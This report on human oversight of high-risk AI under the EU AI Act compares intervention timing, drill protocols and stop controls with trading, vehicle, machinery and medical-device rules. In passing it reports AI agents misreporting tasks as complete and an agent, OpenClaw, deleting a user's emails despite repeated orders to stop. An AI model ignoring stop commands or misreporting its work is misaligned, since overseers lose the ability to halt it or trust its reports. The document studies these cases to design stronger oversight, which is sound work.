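- *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts by itself and a person reviews the action afterwards, with the possibility of reversing it.

AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems, even at high volumes, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. Both of its worked examples, the insulin pump and a system that grants social aid, use this approach. The deployer chooses the level of oversight.

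Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect from an overseer. With an overseer, the system runs by default, and the overseer stands outside the process with the power to prevent or change what it does. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires this second role, held by someone who is prepared for it and able to reduce the risks substantially. A recruiter who has to click "approve" on every rejection, and does so without thinking, is part of the process and does not oversee it.

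In the human-in-the-loop model, a person who reviews decisions one at a time can miss a fault that affects many of them. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections individually may find each one plausible and not notice that the tool mishandles foreign certificates. Only someone who looks at the rejections together can see that fault, and that person must also be able to stop the tool. A log of the 300 approvals would show that a person was present, but it would be very weak evidence of oversight.

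The Act separates the two roles less sharply than Baum and Laux do. Article 14(4)(b) applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so the drafters evidently expected some overseers to decide individual cases. Article 14(5) goes further and makes approval part of the oversight measures. Baum and Laux do not set out to interpret the Act's terms, however, and they accept that one person may hold both roles, although they warn that running a process makes it harder to judge it critically. In such cases, they suggest having someone else review the overall pattern. An employer that follows AESIA's advice could have recruiters approve individual rejections and have a second person, with the power to stop the tool, watch the rejection rate.

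The two accounts also use "on the loop" differently. AESIA uses it to mean review after the action, while Baum and Laux also include a person who can veto an action before it takes effect, as when a rejection waits 24 hours for objections. A deployer that writes "human-on-the-loop" in its documents should say which it means, because a veto can prevent harm that a later review can only try to repair.

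### The timing condition

A person who intervenes has to notice the problem, decide what to do, do it and wait for the system to respond. The intervention succeeds only if

detection + decision + action + halt < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented or undone. The formula is an inference from Article 14(1), which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively"; the Act does not state it. "Halt" here means the time the system takes to respond, even when the overseer changes only one decision. The window closes at a different moment for each kind of override.

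| Act | Latest moment at which it works | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Before the system processes the case | Before the tool scores the application |
| Disregarding an output | Before the output takes effect | Before the rejection email leaves |
| Replacing an output | Before the next step reads the decision | Before the mailing module picks up the result |
| Reversing an output | Before the effect becomes permanent | Before someone else gets the job |
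| Stopping the system | Before the next harmful action | Before the next batch of emails |

In the recruitment case, the tool began to misread certificates on Friday and nobody noticed until Monday. Detection took almost all of that time, so a faster pause button would have saved hardly any of the 300 applicants from rejection. Holding all rejections until a recruiter had checked the weekend's list would have saved them, even though the recruiter arrived no sooner. Baum and Laux likewise argue that, for decisions that wait for a batch review, what matters is whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes.

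The condition is harder to meet when the system is an AI agent, which takes a series of actions on its own to pursue a goal. Suppose a regional benefits agency uses an agent to assess and pay claims for emergency aid, a use that Annex III covers. The agent makes a €200 payment every 10 seconds. After a data error, it starts sending money to the wrong bank accounts, none of which the agency has paid before. The overseer needs 40 seconds to notice the alert, 30 to decide that it is genuine, and 15 to reach the stop control and press it. The agent takes another 10 seconds to halt. In those 95 seconds, it makes nine more payments after the first wrong one, sending a total of €2,000 to the wrong accounts.

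Practice would not solve this. An overseer who cut the total time to 47 seconds would still let four more payments through, and would have to finish within 10 seconds to prevent even the second payment. With nobody on duty for an eight-hour night, the system would make 2,880 payments, totalling €576,000. The agency has to change the design, which it can do in three obvious ways.

It can hold each payment for two minutes before release. The first wrong payment is then still on hold when the agent halts at 95 seconds, so no wrong payment goes out. The agent works as fast as before, but each household gets its money two minutes later. The stop must also freeze the twelve payments on hold at that moment, two of which the agent queued before the error, and someone then has to separate the correct payments from the wrong ones. The delay works only if the alert fires when the agent creates the payment,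 and doesn't help if the first sign of the error is a complaint the next day.

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the error. A cap on total spending would help little here, because it would have to be higher than the €72,000 the agent pays out in a normal hour. A cap of €600 an hour on payments to first-time accounts would let three wrong payments through and block the fourth, even at night. It would not stop other errors, such as payments to households that have been paid before but no longer qualify.

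With prior approval, no payment leaves until a person releases it, so that person has as long as they need to stop it. But if a proper check takes a minute, the agency needs six people approving without a break to keep up with the agent. One person would have only 10 seconds per claim, which would encourage them to approve claims without reading them. The agency would probably do better to require approval only for first-time accounts and delay the other payments.

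A deployer that cannot meet the timing condition for every action may still comply. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, and stopping the system after ten wrong payments still prevents the next thousand. The deployer should be able to state how many actions get through before the halt, which it can measure in a drill, and explain why that much harm is tolerable. Ten wrong insulin doses are not tolerable, but ten misdirected grants may be if the agency can recover the money and pay the right households the same day.

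### Agents and limits set in advance

Sometimes there is no first sign of a problem from which to measure the time for an override. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a late request. Over a week, most of the declined requests turn out to be from students who wanted supervision, a pattern the leader would never have accepted. No single refusal was an error that she could have overridden. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a review of the week's pattern comes after the students have gone without help.

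One proposal is for people to exercise part of their oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to a human. Technical controls hold the agent to this agenda, for instance by blocking certain tools or halting it when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The research leader might add that the agent must pass to a human any supervision request it would otherwise decline. The cap and the approval rule for first-time accounts are simple versions of this approach.

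Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to live intervention and consider it compatible with Article 14. They link the ability to revise the agenda, together with the technical controls, to the override and stop powers in points (d) and (e). The Act's wording supports this only as a complement, because a limit written last month does not let anyone override an output "in any particular situation" today. The deployer still needs a working stop, and the limit can keep the harm small until somebody uses it.

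The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiment showing that overseers can write good agendas or that agents keep to them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, citing a live test of deployed agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise. An overseer should therefore confirm a halt in the payment records and not rely on the agent's message that it has stopped. Baum and colleagues conclude that if the controls cannot yet hold an agent to its agenda, organisations should put off high-risk uses that depend on them. They leave whether going ahead would also breach Article 14 to be decided case by case.

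They also leave open who is responsible for this kind of oversight. They assume for now that the deployer writes the agenda, which fits the deployer's duties under Article 26(1) and (2). But Article 14 binds the provider, and if live intervention alone is not enough for effective oversight of an agent, the provider would have to design the agent so that a deployer can set and revise such limits. The provider might also supply a default agenda, but the Act does not settle how far a deployer may rely on it.

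A deployer that contributes to the system's setup takes a legal risk, because Article 25 makes a deployer a provider if it substantially modifies the system. Baum and colleagues consider it unsettled whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification. The answer probably depends on what the provider planned for. If the benefits agency enters a €600 limit in a field that the vendor built and documented for this, it has hardly modified the system. If the agency rewrites the agent's instructions so that the agent can also reclaim past payments from households, it comes much closer to a substantial modification and may have to answer for the design of the stop function as well as its use.

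## How trading, road vehicle and machinery rules test human intervention

The AI Act does not prescribe a test of whether a recruiter can stop a recruitment tool, so an employer that wants to prove this has to devise its own. Investment firms, carmakers and manufacturers of machines and medical devices already work under rules or standards that call for tests of human intervention. The AI Act does not apply these to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, and an authority could not fine an employer for failing to meet them. They are still useful as analogies, because their drafters had to define a person's ability to intervene in terms a tester can check.

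### Algorithmic trading: the firm tests itself

A faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first alert. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, which the regulation calls the kill functionality. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The kill functionality does not undo completed trades.

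ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities markets authority, allows a trading firm to use a mix of procedures and switches instead of a single button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Every year, the firm must test, without affecting live trading, whether its controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It must also review and test its business continuity arrangements, which include a policy on using the kill functionality and plans for staff absence. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

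Other provisions concern the people involved:

- Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill functionality or be in contact with someone who does.
- The firm must regularly evaluate the skills of the staff who manage its algorithms.
- It must periodically test its communication channels, including out-of-hours contacts, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

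An employer could test its weekend phone list in the same way to find out whether anyone who can pause the recruitment tool answers on a Saturday.

The regulation is vaguer about what counts as a pass. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an event, but the regulation sets no time limit for the cancellation itself beyond the word "immediately". The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, provides a template in which a firm rates its compliance with each article as good, pass, insufficient or not applicable, and gives its reasons. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA also expects an article-by-article assessment with a clear rationale. None of these documents prescribes a timed exercise with the people who would have to make the decision.

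Annual self-assessment, required since 2018, has not made every firm's controls reliable. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national authorities examined a related safeguard, the pre-trade controls that block oversized or mispriced orders. They found in 2024 that most firms had these controls, but that implementation and governance often differed and were "not always robust".

### Automated driving: an authority tests the car

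*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver can do other things but must remain available to take over.

In UN R157, "override" has a narrower meaning than in the AI Act. It means that the driver's input to a control takes priority while the system is still active. A driver who brakes hard with both hands off the wheel overrides the car's speed control, but the system keeps steering and signals the driver to take over. To switch the system off with the brake, the driver must also be holding the wheel. The regulation's introduction says the driver can always override the system, and in May 2026 the UK proposed changing "override" there to "deactivate", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a record of vehicle rule changes.

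When the system reaches its limits, for example at roadworks, it issues a transition demand, a signal to the driver to take over. The warning must intensify after 4 seconds at the latest. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a halt. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand started before it begins to stop, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. The driver has those 10 seconds only because the system keeps driving, and at a steady 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

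The system must also check that someone is there to respond. It can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available. To count as available, the driver must have shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or using the controls, within the last 30 seconds. However, the car may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision.

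A manufacturer must obtain approval for each type of vehicle. The national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, carries out or witnesses tests on a track and then on public roads. The tests must include scenarios in which the driver overrides the system. A checklist covers override by steering, braking and accelerating, and the car's behaviour when the driver ignores a transition demand. Testers must also simulate a fault in at least one unit.

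The pass criteria come from the regulation's technical requirements, which apply across all the conditions the system is designed for. The authority chooses the test conditions, such as the car's speed and the curve of the lane, so the manufacturer gains little by tuning the car to one expected test.

There is no annual retest, but the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the type, and the authority then decides whether to grant a new approval or extend the old one. The authority does not test the people who buy the car. The manufacturer can use trials with real end users in its own validation but does not have to. A car can therefore pass without evidence that an ordinary driver who is busy with an email would take over within 10 seconds.

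These times come from the version that entered into force in January 2023. The UN's vehicle forum has since adopted further amendments, including one on lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025), so a manufacturer would need to check the latest text.

### Machinery and medical devices

ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, third edition, 2015) sets design principles for emergency stops on machines, whatever energy source the machines use. This edition is still current, but a periodic review began in October 2025. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

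Its companion for electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1 (2016, amended in 2021), defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment, and so decides the machine's safe state before anyone needs the button. If a saw blade would keep spinning for half a minute without power, category 1 may be safer because the motor keeps power to brake the blade.

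The manufacturer tests the stop function before the machine goes into use. The machine must stop as designed, and it must not restart merely because someone resets the button. Neither standard sets one stopping time for all machines, so the limit depends on the risk assessment. Under the EU directive on work equipment, the employer must have competent people inspect the machine periodically if wear could make it dangerous.

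A machine's emergency stop works with a single action, whereas a lane keeping system must protect its off switch against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. The rules differ because a halted machine is usually harmless, while switching off lane keeping by accident can leave a moving car with nobody driving it. A recruitment tool's pause button should work like the emergency stop, because an unnecessary pause causes little more than an hour's delay.

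Under IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended in 2020), the manufacturer of a medical device identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, which the standard calls hazard-related use scenarios. Before launch, people who resemble the intended users carry out a selection of these tasks under realistic conditions. For an insulin pump, nurses might have to stop delivery after an overdose alarm, with only the training and manual they would have on the ward.

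The standard sets no minimum success rate. The manufacturer has to analyse the mistakes, find their causes and decide whether a better design could reduce the risk. Suppose 14 out of 15 nurses stop the pump and one silences the alarm instead. Even with a 93% success rate, the manufacturer has to investigate that mistake, because if the two buttons look alike, the same mistake could kill a patient. The manufacturer may have to test again after changing the interface, but the standard sets no fixed interval for retesting.

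### What a deployer can borrow

For trading, road vehicles and machinery, the rules or the manufacturer set at least part of the hazard, the response time and the user's task before the test begins, whereas Article 14 lets all three depend on context.

| Rules | Hazard | Response time | The person's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Faulty orders that disrupt the market | Alert within 5 seconds, cancellation "immediately" | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
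| Automated lane keeping | Collision | Stronger warning within 4 seconds, normally at least 10 seconds to take over | Steer, brake or switch the system off |
| Machinery | Injury from the machine | Depends on the machine's risk assessment | Press the emergency stop |
| Medical devices | Harm from mistakes in use | Depends on the task | Complete the tasks the manufacturer selected |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Any risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | None stated | Understand, override and stop the system, as appropriate and proportionate |

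A deployer can fill these gaps by writing down a pass criterion before the test, so that it cannot define success to fit the result. For the recruitment tool, the criterion might be that any recruiter on duty can hold all unsent rejections within 15 minutes of an alert, and that no rejection goes out after that.

Testing with representative users can also be applied to high-risk AI. The employer should test the recruiter who works weekends, using her own account, because a demonstration by the vendor's trainer would not show whether she has the necessary permissions or skills. The trading rules are the closest model for Article 26(2), because they bind the organisation that uses the algorithm, even if it bought the software.

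Periodic retesting is a third practice worth borrowing. By analogy with trading, testing once a year would be a defensible minimum, but recruitment software may change every month. ESMA suggests that trading firms consider retesting when they change the kill switch logic, replace a data feed or retrain a machine learning component. It also advises them to secure the power to suspend outsourced trading without the supplier's consent, and an employer could ask for the same term in its software contract.

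A deployer could adopt the principle in the lane keeping rules that the system runs only while someone is available to intervene. The recruitment tool, for example, could hold its rejections whenever no recruiter is logged in or nobody acknowledges an alert.

The time limits themselves do not carry over. A ten-second limit may suit a driver, but a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant over days or weeks, and the bank can often reverse the refusal before she loses the house she wanted to buy.

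A more serious difference is that no physical signal prompts a loan officer to stop a wrong credit refusal. A driver can see the car drift, and a machine operator can see a hand near the blade. But if a credit-scoring system misreads a self-employed applicant's income, the loan officer sees a refusal and a score, as they would if the refusal were correct. The officer may be able to stop the system in two seconds but have no reason to do so. A test that begins with an alarm would miss this problem. The bank has to test separately whether its staff notice errors, and it needs monitoring, for instance of refusal rates by type of applicant, to alert them to possible errors.

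The right answer can also be harder to establish in lending than in a machinery test. A saw that keeps turning after someone presses the stop button has clearly failed, but two experienced loan officers may disagree about the same applicant. The bank can fairly grade its overseers only on cases where it has decided the correct answer in advance.

### Where these rules apply in their own right

Some of these rules apply directly to AI built into a regulated product. An insulin pump must satisfy EU medical device law, and manufacturers commonly use IEC 62366-1 to show that people can operate a device safely. If the pump's AI is high-risk, Article 14 will also apply from August 2028. The same user trials could then help show both that nurses can operate the pump safely and that they can override its AI, provided the nurses have to reject a wrong dose as well as stop delivery.

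Articles 14 and 26 do not directly apply to cars or, since the Omnibus, to machinery, because of where Annex I lists them. A lane keeping system still needs approval under the vehicle rules, and most machines still need an emergency stop under machinery law.

ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not apply to it, but a bank must still test the kill functionality on its trading floor every year.

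## How to run a stop and override drill

An override drill is a planned, recorded exercise in which the overseer overrides or stops the system under set conditions. No law or official guide sets out a procedure for one, so the protocol below is this report's own proposal. The acts to demonstrate and the requirement to use the real overseer follow from Articles 14(4) and 26(2). The continuity plan comes from AESIA's non-binding guide, and most of the rest comes from engineering practice. A deployer could run the drill on its own or in front of an inspector.

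### The protocol

1. List the acts to demonstrate, from setting the system aside for one case to stopping it.
2. Write down what counts as a pass, with a date and a signature.
3. Choose the environment, either the live system or a copy with the same flow of data.
4. Use the overseer who would be on duty, with her ordinary account.
5. Trigger a scenario without telling her when.
6. Time how long she takes to notice, decide and act, and how long the system takes to halt.
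7. Check at the far end of the process that the harmful effect did not happen.
8. Restore service.
9. Record every failure, correct it and run the scenario again.

For the drill to pass, the four times in step 6 must add up to less than the intervention window. The pass criteria should also state who may stop the system and on what evidence. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that the Act settles neither point. If the employer doesn't settle them either, the recruiter may spend the start of the drill finding out whether she is allowed to stop the system.

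For an AI agent, the pass criterion can be the number of commands it issues after being told to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent checks the health of a server and receives an order to halt after its first or second command. It passes only if it issues no further commands and reports why it stopped. The order always arrives with work left to do, since an agent that had already finished would issue no more commands anyway.

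The live system has the real accounts and connections, but a planted fault there could cause real people to be rejected. For the same reason, AESIA wants the provider's function for generating deliberate errors to work only in test environments. A copy is safer, but a drill on it proves little if every user has administrator rights or the mailing module is missing, so the copy needs the live tool's permissions and a mail server that collects messages instead of sending them. The employer can then pause the live tool for ten minutes, without planting a fault, to confirm that the button works there too.

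The overseer should know that drills take place but not when, because the time she takes to notice an alert means little if she is waiting for it. The alert has to reach her through the usual channel but direct her to the copy of the tool, or she will pause the live one. Someone else must know about the drill and be able to call it off if a real problem arises. If an inspector is present, the employer can let them pick the scenario and the hour, so that nobody can rehearse for one expected case.

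Timing each stage separately shows where the delay lies. In November 2025, a fault disrupted Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports that an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They stopped the faulty process at 14:24, after spending most of the intervening three hours working out what was wrong.

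The drill should include restoring service, because a stop interrupts work that someone still has to do. AESIA's guide pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, and testing the two together shows whether the organisation can cope while the system is stopped. Restarting can also cause problems. After Cloudflare's repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of another hour.

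### How stop controls fail

Work can keep running after a user stops it, even when the screen shows that it has stopped. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested Crewroom, a program Joshi built that lets language models run commands on a computer. In one of its modes, when a user interrupted a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately showed it as aborted, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three runs.

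A stop control can work as designed but do less than the user expects. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, lets administrators suspend a scheduled job. According to its documentation, suspending a job does not affect runs that have already started, and later runs remain scheduled. An employer whose recruitment tool sends emails through such a job would have to end the current run separately and check what happens to later runs when it lifts the suspension.

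Pressing the stop button once tests only one moment in the process. Joshi recommends stopping an agent in every phase of its work, including while it waits to retry a failed request and while a request for a person's approval is open. In recruitment, the tester could pause the tool while it reads a CV, while a rejection is on hold and while the mailing module is sending. The tester could also have a recruiter pause the tool and a colleague then click "approve" in a window that was already open; the stop has failed if the rejection goes out.

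An automatic update can undo an override. The faulty file behind Cloudflare's outage came from a database query that ran every five minutes, so a bad file could replace a good one minutes later. Engineers had to stop the generation of new files before installing a good one by hand. Nightly re-scoring could likewise undo a recruiter's correction, so the drill has to continue past the next scheduled update before anyone records a pass.

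The overseer may also be unable to reach a control that works. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to terminate the agent on the computer that hosted it. A recruiter who uses a vendor's cloud service has no access to the host computer and could not stop the system this way.

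Yue's commands went to the agent itself, so they could work only if the agent obeyed. Perez argues that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, such as withdrawing the credentials it uses to reach an account. For an agent, this is the control to test in the drill, because a reply to the word "stop" does not show that a person can stop it.

Lack of permission to stop a system may be a more common obstacle than a faulty stop control. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in economic and societal harms, and mostly technical in physical harms and incidents with agents. Model classifications of incident reports give only a rough picture, but these suggest that an employer should check who is allowed to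 stop the system as closely as whether the stop control works.

The overseer may be absent, which is easy to simulate by running the drill while she is on leave. She may also be present and do nothing. Perez recounts how riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove the campaign made the difference. Professionals hesitate too. Pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are required to abandon.

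Finally, the interface can fail along with the system. During the November outage, most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the dashboard because the login page depended on a service that was down, though people already logged in kept their access. Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem because the company secures its internal tools with its own products. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around those products, and the routes reached few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. An employer needs at least one way to stop the AI tool without using its login page.

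### A worked example: 400 applications a day

Suppose an employer's recruitment tool handles 400 applications a day. It extracts the facts from each CV, converts them into numerical form, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same early stages, in which recruiters make the final decision. This employer instead lets the tool reject applicants by itself, but holds each rejection email for four hours.

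The tool works evenly from 8:00 to 18:00, so it processes 40 applications an hour. It rejects three in four, or 30 an hour, so about 120 rejections are on hold at any time in the afternoon. The monitoring software may need up to two hours of wrong rejections before it raises an alert, which leaves two hours before the first wrong email goes out. The employer sets a limit of 60 minutes from alert to halt and keeps the other hour in reserve. It also requires that no rejection email goes out after the halt and that every override remains in place after the nightly re-scoring at 2:00.

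For each stop scenario, the tester makes the copy misread foreign certificates from 13:00. This causes one wrong rejection every ten minutes, starting at 13:05, so the email for the first one is due at 17:05. The alert arrives at 14:30. For these scenarios, the table lists the minutes taken to notice, decide, act and halt.

| Scenario | Time in minutes | What happened downstream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
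| Handle one application without the tool | 5 | Applicant reached the interview list with no score | Pass |
| Disregard a rejection that is on hold | 2 | No email left, and a colleague received the application | Pass |
| Replace a rejection with an invitation | 3 | Re-scoring restored the rejection at 2:00, and the email left at 6:00 | Fail |
| Reverse a rejection already sent | 20 | Applicant received a correction and returned to the list | Pass |
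| Stop on a Tuesday | 11 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 24 | Three emails left after the halt | Fail |
| Stop on a Saturday, usual recruiter on leave | 50 + 15 + 126 + 1 = 192 | Four wrong rejections left before the halt | Fail |
| Stop with the login page down | 8 + 12 + 19 + 2 = 41 | No email left after the halt | Pass |

On Tuesday, the recruiter was well within the limit, and the screen showed "paused" at 14:54. But the mailing module collects each half hour's emails in advance, so it still sent the three due by 15:00. All three dated from before the fault and were correct. The scenario is a fail anyway, because the three emails could have been wrong if the alert had come later. The vendor corrected the module before the remaining stop scenarios.

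On Saturday, the alert went to the inbox of the recruiter on leave, and her deputy opened it 50 minutes later. At 15:35 he decided to stop the tool, but the pause button was greyed out because only administrators could use it. He reached an administrator by phone two hours later. The pause control took one minute to halt the tool, which stopped at 17:42, after the emails due at 17:05, 17:15, 17:25 and 17:35 had gone out.

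In the last scenario, the recruiter could not log in and phoned the IT desk, which disconnected the mail service. The tool kept scoring in the background, so someone had to check those scores before reconnecting the mail service.

The live system has these problems too. Until the deputy has the right permissions, the employer has nobody on Saturdays with the authority that Article 26(2) requires, so it should hold all weekend rejections until Monday. The record of each failure should also include the dated correction and the successful rerun, in case an authority asks for it.

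Restoring service raised a staffing problem. Reading 400 applications at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is a full day's work for more than four recruiters, and the employer has only two. Its continuity plan could provide for holding applications for a few days and telling applicants about the delay, which harms few of them. Without such a plan, the recruiters would be under pressure to restart the tool before anyone had found the fault.

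### What repetition buys

A stop that worked once may still fail often. If a control fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

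Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 clean trials, the upper bound is about 3/60, or 5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single successful demonstration therefore rules out little more than a control that nearly always fails. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause. If its true failure rate was 10%, a single demonstration would pass nine times out of ten, while 30 runs in a row would all pass only about 4% of the time. Joshi recommends 30 repetitions for the phases in which two events can collide, such as a stop that arrives while an approval request is open.

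A script can press pause 60 times overnight on the copy and count the emails that leave afterwards. The employer cannot surprise its recruiters 60 times, because they would expect the drill after the first few attempts. If it runs four drills a year with real people and all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 53%. The script is therefore better suited to measuring the software's reliability, and the human drills to finding faults such as a missing permission, which one attempt is enough to expose. The employer should report the results separately, because the script does not test whether anyone answers the phone on a Saturday.

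The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases that matter. Cloudflare (2025) had used one of its kill switches several times and had a written procedure for it. On 5 December 2025, its staff followed that procedure but applied the switch to a type of rule they had never used it on. This exposed an error that had been in the code for years, and requests making up about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Repeating the familiar case would not have revealed the error, so spreading 60 trials over different phases, fault types and loads is better than repeating one scenario 60 times. The count should also restart after any correction to the software, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

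### Confirming a control or testing it

Not everyone treats override as something to test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 66 verification activities, sorted into controls and tests. Controls are process-based safeguards such as governance structures and documentation, while tests are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves under specified conditions.

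They class manual override as a control. The assessor is to "confirm" that a human operator can take control of the system at any time during operation. All seven of their activities for human agency and oversight are controls, and so is the fallback that hands over to a person when the system fails. They class stress testing and chaos engineering as tests. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately inject faults to see whether a system can handle them.

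There is a case for this choice, because whether a deployer has given someone the right to intervene is partly an organisational fact, which an assessor can establish from documents and permissions. Buscemi and colleagues also describe controls and tests as complementary and invite others to extend their list. An assessor could also confirm the override by trying it.

But the classification does not require that. The assessor of the recruitment tool could read the manual, see the pause button and record the override as confirmed. The assessor would then miss the three emails sent after the halt, the overwritten invitation and the 192 minutes on Saturday, because each appears only when someone uses the control and follows the effect downstream. The classification also produces no measurement that a deployer could compare with the intervention window.

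Their own case study, which applies the list to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles at Scania, a Swedish manufacturer, shows this gap. The entry for stress testing reports an evaluation under heavy simulated traffic. The entry for manual override says that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and relabel data "during development", although the activity concerns control during operation. A deployer that uses the list should add a test of the override. Following the method of chaos engineering, the deployer can inject a fault into the copy and check whether a person can halt the system.

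### When to repeat the drill

A drill result applies only to the software, people and workflow tested. Buscemi and colleagues list model updates, shifts in the data and changes in the context of use as reasons to reassess a system, and AESIA also singles out new versions. Neither source sets an interval for override drills, so the yearly minimum borrowed from the trading rules can be used when nothing has changed.

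Some changes require only part of the protocol. After a new software version, the employer can rerun the scripted stops and the override that must persist after re-scoring, then have one recruiter pause the copy by hand. Since vendors often update cloud tools without asking, the contract should require notice of each release. A new recruiter needs a drill with her own account, including the scenario where the login page is down. A change in permissions or the weekend rota is reason to repeat the Saturday scenario.

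A change to the workflow can make the pass criteria obsolete. Suppose the employer cuts the hold from four hours to one so that applicants hear sooner. If monitoring needs up to two hours to raise an alert, the first wrong emails may already have gone out by then, and a recruiter could meet the 60-minute limit but still be too late to stop them. The employer would have to speed up the monitoring or restore the longer hold, and write new criteria before running the drill again.

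## Evidence that the assigned person has the competence and authority to override

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The deputy in the Saturday drill could not use the pause button, so he lacked the required authority. The AI Act does not define any of these four terms, so the interpretations below are inferences from the wording and from Recital 91, under which overseers should be able "to properly fulfil" their tasks.

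### Competence

To oversee the recruitment tool, a person has to understand both recruitment and the tool. She must recognise that a Brazilian nursing diploma qualifies an applicant for the vacancy, and know that a low score may mean only that the tool could not read the diploma. Her work history is good evidence that she knows recruitment, but not that she understands the tool. A senior title may not prove either, for example if the head of HR last read an application ten years ago.

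Professional experience doesn't automatically make someone good at judging AI advice. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, made this point about judges in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Judges have extensive legal training, but he found little literature on how to improve their judgement of AI advice.

A recruiter's judgement may also depend on the tool she is meant to check. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own view and then compare it with the system's from people who use the system to think, so that its representations become part of their judgement. If a new recruiter learned what a good application looks like from the tool's scores, its mistakes will probably look right to her. The employer can ask her to rate a set of applications before she sees any scores, and keep a record of her answers and reasons. The employer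 needs a separate test to show whether she catches wrong outputs in daily work.

### Training, and the literacy duty in Article 4

Employers usually document competence with a certificate. Without an assessment, a certificate shows at most that someone attended a course. A better record lists the version of the tool, the known weaknesses the course covered, each person's result and what the employer did about anyone who failed. An inspector has reason to doubt the training if everyone in the company holds the same certificate, or if the course predates an update that, for example, made a recruitment tool misread foreign diplomas. The inspector could ask the recruiter what a low score means, which would take a minute and might show whether the recruiter understands the tool.

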